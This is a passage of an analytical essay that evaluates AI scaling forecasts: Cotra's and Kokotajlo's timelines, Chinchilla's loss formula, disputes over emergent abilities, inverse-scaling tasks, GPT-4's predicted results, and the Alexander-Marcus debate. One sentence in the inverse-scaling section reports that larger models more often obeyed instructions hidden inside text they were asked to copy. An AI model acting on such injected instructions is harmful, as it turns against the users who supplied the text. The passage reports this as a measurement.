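Cotra's median also moved, to 2040 by August 2022. One reason was that Cotra had lowered the bar to AI able to do most AI research, since it could speed up the work on everything else. Cotra also gave explicit weight to the idea of scaling a language model to roughly the size of a brain and adding some reinforcement learning. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10 percent chance to the near-full automation of AI research within the year, according to a summary of the forecasts on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence. About two months later, in the blog's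 *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra judged the January forecasts for software engineering already much too conservative.

DeepMind's finding, published with Chinchilla, that models needed more text had opposite effects on Finnveden's and Cotra's forecasts. In Finnveden's extrapolation from benchmarks, a given score now took less compute. Cotra's brain-based estimates went up, because they start from a fixed model size and then work out how much text the model needs. When Finnveden reran them in the comments under the PaLM post, the median compute rose about 300-fold. More efficient training pushed AGI further away in Cotra's method because it assumes that the model must be the size of a brain, which an extrapolation from benchmarks does not need to assume.

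### Kokotajlo's history of the future

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, admired Cotra's framework but thought much less compute would be enough. In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story that he meant as one plausible path. Its details could easily turn out wrong, so it was a stricter test than a list of safe predictions.

| Year | Forecast | Result | Part played by pretraining |
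|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies tune large models, trained on images as well as text, into chatbots that are fun but not very useful | Largely right. ChatGPT came out in November, though it handled only text | The basis, with fine-tuning on top |
| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the hype is intense | Right on hype, about right on cost: GPT-4 cost over $100 million | Direct: the forecast is about larger runs |
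| 2024 | Nothing much bigger appears, the largest run is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and hype fades | Close on compute, by outside estimates. Wrong on hype | The forecast is that growth pauses |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Right, but three years late: Meta's Cicero did roughly this in November 2022 | One component, with reinforcement learning |
| 2026 | AI assistants that can act for their users arrive | Right. Agents of this kind are in wide use | One component, with reinforcement learning |

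The 2024 entry deserves the most credit because it quantified growth in the size of the largest training runs. Many enthusiasts wrongly expected each year's largest run to be much larger than the last.

In Kokotajlo's story, models improve up to 2023 because developers pretrain bigger ones. After that, developers put pretrained models inside larger systems, which the story calls "bureaucracies", and train each whole system by reinforcement learning. It also becomes fashionable to let models run for longer before they answer. Kokotajlo had the details wrong, since the reasoning models of 2024 were mostly single models writing out long chains of thought, but he recognisably predicted the use of inference compute three years early. So one of the best forecasts of the period came from someone who took scaling very seriously and still expected pretraining to stop being the main source of gains.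 His forecast supports the ability claim but not the sufficiency claim.

### "The Game is Over!"

In May 2022 DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind trained it much like a language model, turning words, pixels and recorded actions into one stream of tokens to predict. When a journalist wrote that Gato showed AGI was still far off, Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

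The remark became famous as a pure statement of faith in scaling, but the rest of the message was more modest. De Freitas listed the remaining work, including better memory, faster sampling, more kinds of data and greater efficiency, and said that solving those problems would deliver AGI. He gave no date or size, so there is little to score. His forecast is also weaker than the sufficiency claim, because it depends on someone solving the problems he listed.

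That month, Gwern (2022) made more specific two-year forecasts in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* and later added comments on how they had turned out.

The forecast most directly about pretraining was that parameter counts would stop growing. Given the Chinchilla result, Gwern expected PaLM to remain the largest of the dense models like GPT-3. Google's report on its next model, quoted in Willison's *PaLM 2*, describes that model as significantly smaller than PaLM but trained with more compute. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters. Leading developers have mostly stopped publishing sizes, so a larger dense model may exist, but as far as outsiders can tell the forecast was right. It also corrected Gwern's own 2020 forecast of models with trillions of parameters.

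Gwern listed mathematics as a wildcard, guessing that automated theorem proving might be near a phase transition, with sudden progress after years of slow work. The guess was a very good one. In July 2024, two months after the two-year forecast period ended, DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Gwern had expected progress to come from language models that could code, written-out reasoning, tree search and more compute. AlphaProof combined a pretrained model with search and a great deal of reinforcement learning, so pretraining supplied part of the method, as Gwern had predicted.

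Other forecasts did less well. Gwern expected the largest vision models to resist deceptive images without special effort, and says this is still unproven because researchers dropped the subject. Gwern also expected models to routinely keep learning after release, and thinks the research supports this, but developers don't do it. Gwern hoped a scaled-up successor to Gato might make general-purpose agents ready to use, but that was never tested. After ChatGPT, Google merged its two AI laboratories and directed DeepMind's effort toward a rival chatbot.

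ChatGPT was also the miss that Gwern considers most important. Gwern had predicted that the largest companies would fear bad publicity too much to give the public direct access to their models, and would keep them behind search results and similar products. Within months of ChatGPT's release, those companies were racing to launch their own chatbots. Gwern doesn't much regret the error, on the grounds that nobody at OpenAI saw it coming either. Loss curves could not have predicted the cause of the race, which by Gwern's account was a somewhat improved version of InstructGPT (a GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback) with a more convenient web page.

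## 2022 to 2023: whether new abilities emerged as expected

Gwern's forecast that parameter counts would stop growing relied on work DeepMind had published two months earlier. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how developers should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Kaplan's team had advised spending most of it on size. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that each doubling of model size should come with a doubling of text.

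Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan's team used the same schedule in short and long runs for gradually shrinking the adjustments that training makes to the parameters. This made the short runs perform worse than they could have and distorted the comparison between the effects of model size and the amount of training text.

### Chinchilla and forecasts stated in parameters

The DeepMind team fitted its results with a formula that has three terms:

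$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the floor, which even a perfect predictor could not get below. The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens. The fitted constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and for Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give:

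$$\text{Gopher: } 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993$$
$$\text{Chinchilla: } 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936$$

Most of Gopher's reducible loss came from training on too little text. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3, and Chinchilla's ratio became the rule of thumb.

The formula's constants are uncertain. DeepMind had used it to estimate that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.46, with a confidence interval too narrow to include the 0.49 and 0.50 from the team's other two methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data and challenged the confidence intervals, but the advice to increase model size and training text together still held.

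That advice undermined any forecast stated in parameters. Gwern had expected models to solve the WinoGrande test by 10 trillion parameters. Growing GPT-3 to that size takes about 250 times its compute under Kaplan's recipe. Under DeepMind's, it takes 216 trillion tokens and about 41,000 times the compute. The same forecast could therefore describe two training runs whose compute differs by a factor of more than 150. Forecasts stated in loss or compute held up better. Meta's LLaMA-13B later beat GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions with less compute and a thirteenth of the parameters.

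Chinchilla was also good evidence for the ability claim. Better pretraining gave it lower loss than Gopher for the same compute, and it did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 varied language tasks and four of MMLU's 57 subjects. Better pretraining also raised its MMLU score above the 63.4 percent that Steinhardt's forecasters had expected for June 2023, more than a year before that date.

### Abilities that appeared with size

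The 62 tasks came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 442 authors, built to test what language models could and could not do. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2023), the paper on BIG-bench, reports that scores on some tasks rose suddenly once models reached a critical size, a pattern it calls "breakthrough" behaviour. These tasks often had several steps or a brittle scoring method.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the jumps a name. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. Their examples include these:

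| Task | Smallest model above chance | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, averaged over 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

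Word in Context is the most informative case. OpenAI suggested that GPT-3 might have failed it because the model reads only from left to right, and proposed a model that reads in both directions. Chinchilla failed too. PaLM also reads from left to right, and its 62-billion-parameter version stayed at chance, but its 540-billion-parameter version succeeded. A defender of scaling would therefore have been right to predict that a larger model could succeed without the change in design.

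The scale at which an ability emerged varied between models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3, almost three times as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may explain this. They also warn that some abilities may never emerge, such as those needed for tasks very unlike anything in the training text.

Some techniques also worked only with large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, an early use of inference compute, beat ordinary prompting only when the model had been pretrained with at least about 10²³ FLOP.

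Nost's worry about prompts applies here too. Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks without solved examples in the prompt and found almost no emergent abilities, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). The two exceptions tested memory and grammar. This suggests that part of what emerged was skill at using examples, which is itself a useful ability.

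### Whether the scoring created the jumps

Suppose that a task needs an answer of ten tokens, and that the model gets a point only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the model earns the point with probability $p^{10}$:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
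| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

As accuracy per token rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95, the score for exact answers rises from 0.11 to 0.60. A model in the top row would probably score zero on a 100-question test and seem unable to do the task at all.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that apparent jumps in ability can result from how researchers measure performance. Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they went back to marking whole answers right or wrong but added many more questions, even the small models did better than chance.

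Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the cases of emergence that other researchers had reported on BIG-bench. Over 92 percent used one of two all-or-nothing scores, which gave credit only if the model matched the right answer exactly or, on multiple-choice questions, gave the right option the highest probability. They then deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in small image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images correctly in a row. The paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Despite its title, the researchers claimed only that the reported abilities might be products of the scoring, not that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

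Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can measure the wrong thing. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also question the threshold the Stanford team used to detect jumps on BIG-bench. Four models of increasing size that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get an "emergence score" of 8.5, far below the threshold of 100.

The first objection matters more for judging forecasts. A person who needs correct sums has no use for a model that gets nine out of ten digits right, so the strict score is closer to what people mean by an ability. The Stanford argument shows that steady improvement in accuracy per token can produce a sudden gain in usefulness. This should make the gain easier to predict, but only for someone who chose the task in advance and measured that accuracy on it.

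Some jumps also remain when answers get partial credit. The Google team that introduced the term "emergent abilities" had already compared scoring methods, and Berti and colleagues list four of the team's tasks, including French-to-English translation, on which smoother scores still rose sharply.

### Abilities that begin at a level of loss

Chinchilla had shown that size predicted ability poorly, so loss was the obvious alternative. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and gave each copy 12 tests. Copies with the same loss got nearly the same scores whatever their size, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained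 briefly to the same loss.

On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were exam questions and math word problems, each in English and Chinese versions. On these, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose.

The team then rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the right option and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities across all the options. A model that gives each of four options a probability of one quarter gets a Brier score of 0.75. No model did better than that before the threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the flat stretch.

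This result partly supports both sides. Anyone who had tested only models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen no progress on these exams and no sign that it was coming. But scores climbed gradually once loss fell below that threshold, so a developer whose model had just crossed it could have extrapolated later gains.

Du and colleagues warn that the loss threshold of 2.2 does not apply to models trained on other text, and that further thresholds at lower loss are not guaranteed. Berti and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching perplexity but very different abilities.

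Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on tasks such as counting and addition. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point. Near the critical size, some models learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. If large models behave the same way, a forecaster could estimate the odds that a planned model will gain an ability, but a developer who can afford to train only one might still be surprised by the result.

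Sun and Wang analysed the scores of thousands of public models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp jumps. The models differed in training text and post-training, so their thresholds for a jump may also have differed, which would make the combined scores look smooth.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The ability claim would be harder to defend if lower loss made models worse. In 2022 researchers offered prizes for tasks that showed this, with $100,000 for the best. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 entries, 11 of which won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers also tested the entries on Anthropic and DeepMind models that the entrants could not use, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3.

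One winning task, Memo Trap, asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish it with "fonder", because they had learned the proverb better. Another task redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. In a third, Hindsight Neglect, someone takes a bet with a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The task asks whether taking the bet was right. In all the solved examples in the prompt, good bets had won and bad bets had lost, so larger models learned the rule that winning makes a bet right. Smaller models learned neither this rule nor the correct one, and performed at chance.

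These failures follow from the training objective. Training a model to predict human text rewards it for knowing proverbs and common mistakes, even when the user wants something else. However, the organisers gave no second or grand prize, partly because no entry showed convincingly that such failures would matter in practice.

Most of the trends then changed direction. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Adding one solved example to the prompt ended the decline on those four. The team suggested, but did not test, that medium-sized models can do an easier task that resembles the real one, and that only large models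 can tell the two apart.

Scores on Memo Trap eventually rose with scale, but the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest. GPT-4 solved Hindsight Neglect in 2023. The opposite pattern appeared on a contest task that tested whether a model would ignore instructions hidden in text it was meant to copy. Models improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP and then got worse, because the larger ones were better at following instructions, including the hidden ones.

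Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse, making up between 4 and 11 percent of each benchmark. The study selected these problems because larger models did worse on them, so some may have been included by chance. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that when the same forecasts were scored by two different rules, more capable models did better under one and worse under the other.

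### What could have refuted the forecast

By 2022 many defenders of scaling held that new abilities would emerge, but that nobody could predict which ones. This forecast would have been wrong if a much larger pretraining run had lowered the loss without raising scores above chance on any task where smaller models had been at chance. PaLM, trained with eight times GPT-3's compute, was a fair test, and it rose above chance on Word in Context and several BIG-bench tasks. These gains came from pretraining, without reinforcement learning, so the forecast was right about the method as well as the result.

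However, this test was easy to pass. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that BIG-bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, and a few of them would show a jump by luck. A stricter forecast would have listed tasks in advance and said how many of them models would learn to do. Wei and colleagues provided material for such a forecast by listing dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest models did no better than chance, many of them involving abstract reasoning such as chess or hard mathematics. They called these tasks prime candidates for future emergence, but didn't predict how many would emerge or how much compute that would take.

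Researchers have since become better at predicting scores on tasks they have already chosen. One method has a small model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds, which distinguishes a success rate of one in 10,000 from zero. Another predicts loss from compute and then the score from loss. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) included the amount of text in the prompt in its formula and accurately predicted the scores of two Llama 2 models.

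These methods still need a trend to extend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found little agreement on how to make such predictions, and noted that results from small models don't predict those of larger ones if the curve changes shape in between. Six months later, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still called reliable prediction a challenge. OpenAI matched abilities to levels of loss in 2026, but for models it had already trained.

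Post-training has made the problem harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that models with similar training compute can score very differently, depending on how much of their ability post-training has brought out.

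## 2023: GPT-4 as the strongest confirmation

Most people who made forecasts about larger models were predicting models that others would build, but OpenAI could make forecasts about its own. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, together with forecasts it had made before training ended. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares those forecasts with the results but leaves out the model's size, architecture, training compute and most details of its data.

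### Forecasting the loss and the coding scores

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of small models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results. OpenAI measured the loss on its own codebase, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

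This was a harder test than GPT-3. In 2020 the power law had held for two more orders of magnitude of compute, and OpenAI now extrapolated across four. But OpenAI published the curve as a chart without the constants, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

The second forecast was about HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of the logarithms of these rates also followed a power law in training compute, $C$:

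$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log \text{pass rate}(C)] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The average is over a set of problems $P$, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. Suppose a small model solves a typical problem in 1 percent of its attempts, which makes the left side 4.6, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side by 0.6. The typical pass rate then rises to 6, 19 and 37 percent over three tenfold increases. A test that gave each model one attempt per problem would show almost no successes at first and then a rapid rise, but the formula makes that rise predictable.

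The small models used for this forecast had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that its forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

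The method works only if small models solve a problem at least occasionally. Otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate, so OpenAI could not have used it to forecast an ability that all its small models lacked. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, citing Hindsight Neglect, the betting task on which GPT-4 reversed the decline in accuracy seen in earlier models.

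*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) gives another reason that multiple-choice exams are hard to forecast. A model may give the right option a steadily higher probability as it grows, but it scores a point only if that probability is higher than the probability of each wrong option. Those probabilities also change with scale, so a forecaster has to predict them too. OpenAI published no advance forecast of GPT-4's exam scores, although those results made the model famous.

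### The scores

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics word problems | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval, Python programming | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| WinoGrande, what an ambiguous word refers to | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |

The GSM8K row probably exaggerates the difference. OpenAI had included practice problems from GSM8K and from MATH, the competition benchmark, in GPT-4's pretraining data. It advised treating the score as between a true few-shot result and the result of training specifically for the benchmark. OpenAI also had GPT-4 write out its reasoning, which its results table mentions only for GPT-4. A quarter of HumanEval overlapped with the training data, but leaving out those problems lowers GPT-4's score only from 67.0 to 65.6 percent.

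GPT-4 did not improve on every exam. Its grade on the Advanced Placement calculus exam rose from 1 to 4 out of 5, but its grades on the two Advanced Placement English exams stayed at 2, and its score on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, did not change.

The bar exam result received the most attention because OpenAI said it put GPT-4 in about the top 10 percent of test takers. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, disputed the percentile. The comparison came from a February sitting in Illinois, and most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so* reports that GPT-4 would have been near the 68th percentile among July candidates, and that the researchers behind the original test reject this conclusion. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time takers and a little below the middle of those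 who passed. On the essays alone, it was near the 15th percentile of those who passed, and even that may be too high because the graders had not used the official marking guide.

The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 matters more for judging the effect of scale than GPT-4's rank does. Martínez's method puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the improvement is still very large.

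### What the base model could already do

OpenAI tested GPT-4's base model and the finished model, which had been trained further with human feedback (RLHF), on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the finished model 74.0 percent. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

Scores on individual exams changed more. After RLHF, the microeconomics score fell from 90.0 to 76.7 percent, and the chemistry score rose from 58.3 to 71.7 percent. These exams are short, so the differences amount to four questions out of 30 and eight out of 60. The gains and losses largely cancel out in the average.

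The first four rows of the table above also show the base model's scores, which OpenAI measured before applying any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore cannot explain the scores on MMLU or HumanEval, which makes GPT-4 unusually clean evidence for the ability claim.

RLHF did make a difference on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF. But RLHF also made the model's confidence in an answer match its chance of being right much less closely than it had in the base model, where the match was quite close.

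The comparison covers only multiple-choice questions. OpenAI thought comparing essays would be unfair because the finished model was better at following the instructions. The prompts also contained worked examples and had the model explain its reasoning before choosing an answer, so both versions had some help from inference compute. The result applies only to the human-feedback training of the time. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a different method and could have a much larger effect on exam scores.

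### How much of the jump came from scale

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that OpenAI used around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. *GPT-4 Predictions*, an outsider's forecast of the model, cites Epoch AI's figure of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3. GPT-4 therefore used about 64 times as much compute, or closer to 70 times by slightly different estimates. To the nearest power of ten, this matches the forecast by Gwern and Jones of a training run 100 times larger. It is still a little below Gwern's range of 100 to 1,000 times, unless gains from better methods also count.

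Those scores don't show the effect of this 64-fold step, because the comparison starts from GPT-3.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. GPT-3 scored 77.7 percent on WinoGrande, so about two-fifths of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had already happened by GPT-3.5.

Much else changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4:

- **Data.** OpenAI added licensed text, more recent web pages and mathematics practice problems. GPT-4 can also take images as input.
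- **Architecture.** OpenAI disclosed only that GPT-4 is a Transformer. Outsiders have widely reported that it is a mixture of experts, which OpenAI has not confirmed.
- **Post-training.** GPT-3 was a plain base model when it came out, and GPT-4 had RLHF.
- **Testing.** On most multiple-choice tests OpenAI had scored GPT-3 by which answer's text the model found most probable. It showed GPT-4 all the options and asked for a letter.

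The effect of scale is easier to isolate within OpenAI's own series of models. The small models used the same methods as GPT-4, so the improvement in loss and coding from the smallest to the largest came from using more compute to train models with more parameters on more text.

For the step from GPT-3, DeepMind's loss formula offers a rough answer. *GPT-4 Predictions* used the same approach: estimate the compute, work out the best division between parameters and text, and then calculate the loss. With Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives:

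| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Calculated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI built it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 |
| GPT-3's compute, better divided | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 1.96 |
| GPT-4's compute, divided the same way | 410 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.84 |

About a quarter of the fall in loss comes from dividing the compute better, and about three quarters from having more of it. GPT-4's compute removes more than half of GPT-3's loss above 1.69, the lowest loss the formula allows. These losses are calculated for hypothetical models, since OpenAI has not published how it divided GPT-4's compute.

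A calculation from algorithmic progress gives a similar share. OpenAI trained the two models about two years apart. If better methods raised efficiency by 90 to 200 percent a year, the range of estimates mentioned in connection with Cotra's forecast, they multiplied effective compute by 3.6 to 9 over that period. Total effective compute would then have grown about 230- to 580-fold, with physical compute supplying between two-thirds and three-quarters of that growth, counted in orders of magnitude. So scale, meaning more compute, probably accounts for most of GPT-4's improvement in predicting text. The share for any single test could be quite different, particularly for GSM8K.

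In *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, the forecaster judged their predictions of loss and some abilities fairly accurate, even though they had assumed no major advance in algorithms. The predictions about abilities are easier to check, because OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on private code, and that figure can't be compared with a forecast based on DeepMind's formula, which describes loss on other text.

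### Alexander's forecast and Marcus's lists

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had made a much simpler forecast in June 2022. In *My Bet*, subtitled "AI Size Solves Flubs", he described a cycle in which a company releases a model, a critic finds trivial tasks it fails and concludes that they need true intelligence, and a year or two later a larger model of the same kind does them. Alexander expected the cycle to continue. His formal bet, with a reader called Vitor, was about image generators, but his evidence came from language models.

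The critic was usually Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argues that a system needs explicit models of the world to reason reliably. In January 2020 Marcus listed simple prompts that defeated GPT-2. Given a sentence about adding one trophy to two others, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It completed a sentence about someone who grew up in Hamburg by saying that the person spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's failures. In one example, a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person died.

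Alexander gave a sample of these prompts to the latest version of GPT-3. It correctly answered between five and seven of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking is, and 4.5 of six from the second list.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then ran 80 prompts from their full set of tests:

| Result | GPT-3 in 2020 | GPT-3 in 2022 |
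|---|---|---|
| Success | 45% | 50% |
| Failure | 45% | 40% |
| Flawed | 10% | 10% |

Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had tested only prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. The new version did better on some prompts and worse on others. In 2020 GPT-3 had worked out that six frogs become seven when two leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five. Davis and Marcus found the new version less bizarre and its errors subtler. They marked strictly, failing an otherwise sensible answer about eating soup because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. Even so, their larger test is better evidence than Alexander's six prompts, and it shows only a slight gain.

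It was also doubtful that size had caused the gain. Alexander called the new version bigger, but Davis and Marcus identified it as text-davinci-002, and Marcus described it as InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3. OpenAI had not said that the new version was larger than the original. So comparing the two versions of GPT-3 was a poor test of whether larger size fixes mistakes, whatever the scores.

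GPT-4 was a better test because it used far more compute. Soon after its release, a LessWrong user reported in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* that it answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's post correctly. Commenters objected that the prompts had been on the internet for years and might be in the training data. This is possible, but most of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021, after Marcus's 2020 articles quoting the wrong answers but before Alexander's post with the better ones. One commenter also reworded a couple of the examples, and GPT-4 did just as well.

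Alexander's forecast was right about the result and the date, since GPT-4 came out nine months after the post. It was at least partly right about how the result would be achieved. GPT-4 was trained with much more compute, but the user tested the finished model, and nobody published the base model's answers to the same prompts.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus had answered Alexander in June 2022, well before GPT-4. He argued in *What does it mean when an AI fails* that his case had never depended on particular examples. Larger models got more individual prompts right because they had seen more text, he said, but they still had no models of the world behind their answers. He offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, assuming it had basically the same architecture with more data.

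Alexander refused the bet because he expected them to find such failures too. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he asked why improvement should stop short of human level when Marcus agreed that each GPT was better than the last. He also questioned whether silly mistakes prove that a mind has no model of the world, since five-year-olds make them too and nobody concludes that they lack some essential part of the brain. When he gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, the child got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3.

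Marcus would probably have won the bet. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 made simple reasoning errors, and Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, used 21 problems to argue that it could not reason at all. But winning the bet would not have shown that scaling had stopped working, because a model can fail many problems that a critic chooses and still be much better than its predecessor.

After GPT-4's release, Marcus wrote in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* that the model was amazing and its test results astonishing, but he thought it only quantitatively better than GPT-3.5. He thought it still had the old problems with truth and reliability, and was not the massive win for scaling that enthusiasts had promised. It is hard to tell whether an improvement is quantitative or qualitative. When a model passes a prompt that it used to fail, an enthusiast can call that a new ability and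 a critic can call it a higher success rate, as in the dispute over emergence.

Marcus's complaint about secrecy is stronger. He argued that nobody outside OpenAI could explain the model's successes or predict its failures without knowing its size, architecture or data. The lack of this information also limits every estimate of how much scale contributed. The accurate forecasts of loss and coding scores are a partial answer, because they show that OpenAI could predict some results from compute alone once it had fixed its methods.

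### Which claims GPT-4 supports

GPT-4 is very strong evidence for the loss claim. OpenAI predicted the model's loss in advance, extrapolating across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, and the method it had specified gave the right answer.

GPT-4 supports the ability claim strongly in general but less strongly in detail. The base model scored far higher than GPT-3.5 on very different kinds of tests, and Finnveden's 2020 extrapolation had predicted its average score on four of them roughly correctly. But coding is the only ability OpenAI is known to have forecast before training ended, and it did so only for problems that its small models could sometimes solve.

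GPT-4 gives little support to the sufficiency claim. The finished model got five of 25 questions right on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest with five options per question, which is no better than guessing. It ranked in the bottom 5 percent on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and it did not learn from experience. A believer in pretraining could reasonably expect a larger run to fix the contest scores, as larger models had solved the prompts Marcus used. It is less clear how a larger run would let a model keep learning after training.

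Alexander was not confident in the sufficiency claim either. In his second post, he gave a 90 percent chance that AGI, when it came, would build in some important way on the deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave only a 40 percent chance that it would arrive without another paradigm shift, needing only additions such as sensors and longer memory for text.

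## 2023 to mid-2024: forecasts made after GPT-4

Alexander wrote as an outsider, but after GPT-4 the best-known forecasts came mostly from people who ran AI companies or had recently worked for one. They had seen results that outsiders had not, and several were raising money for larger training runs. The verdicts in this table are as of December 2026.

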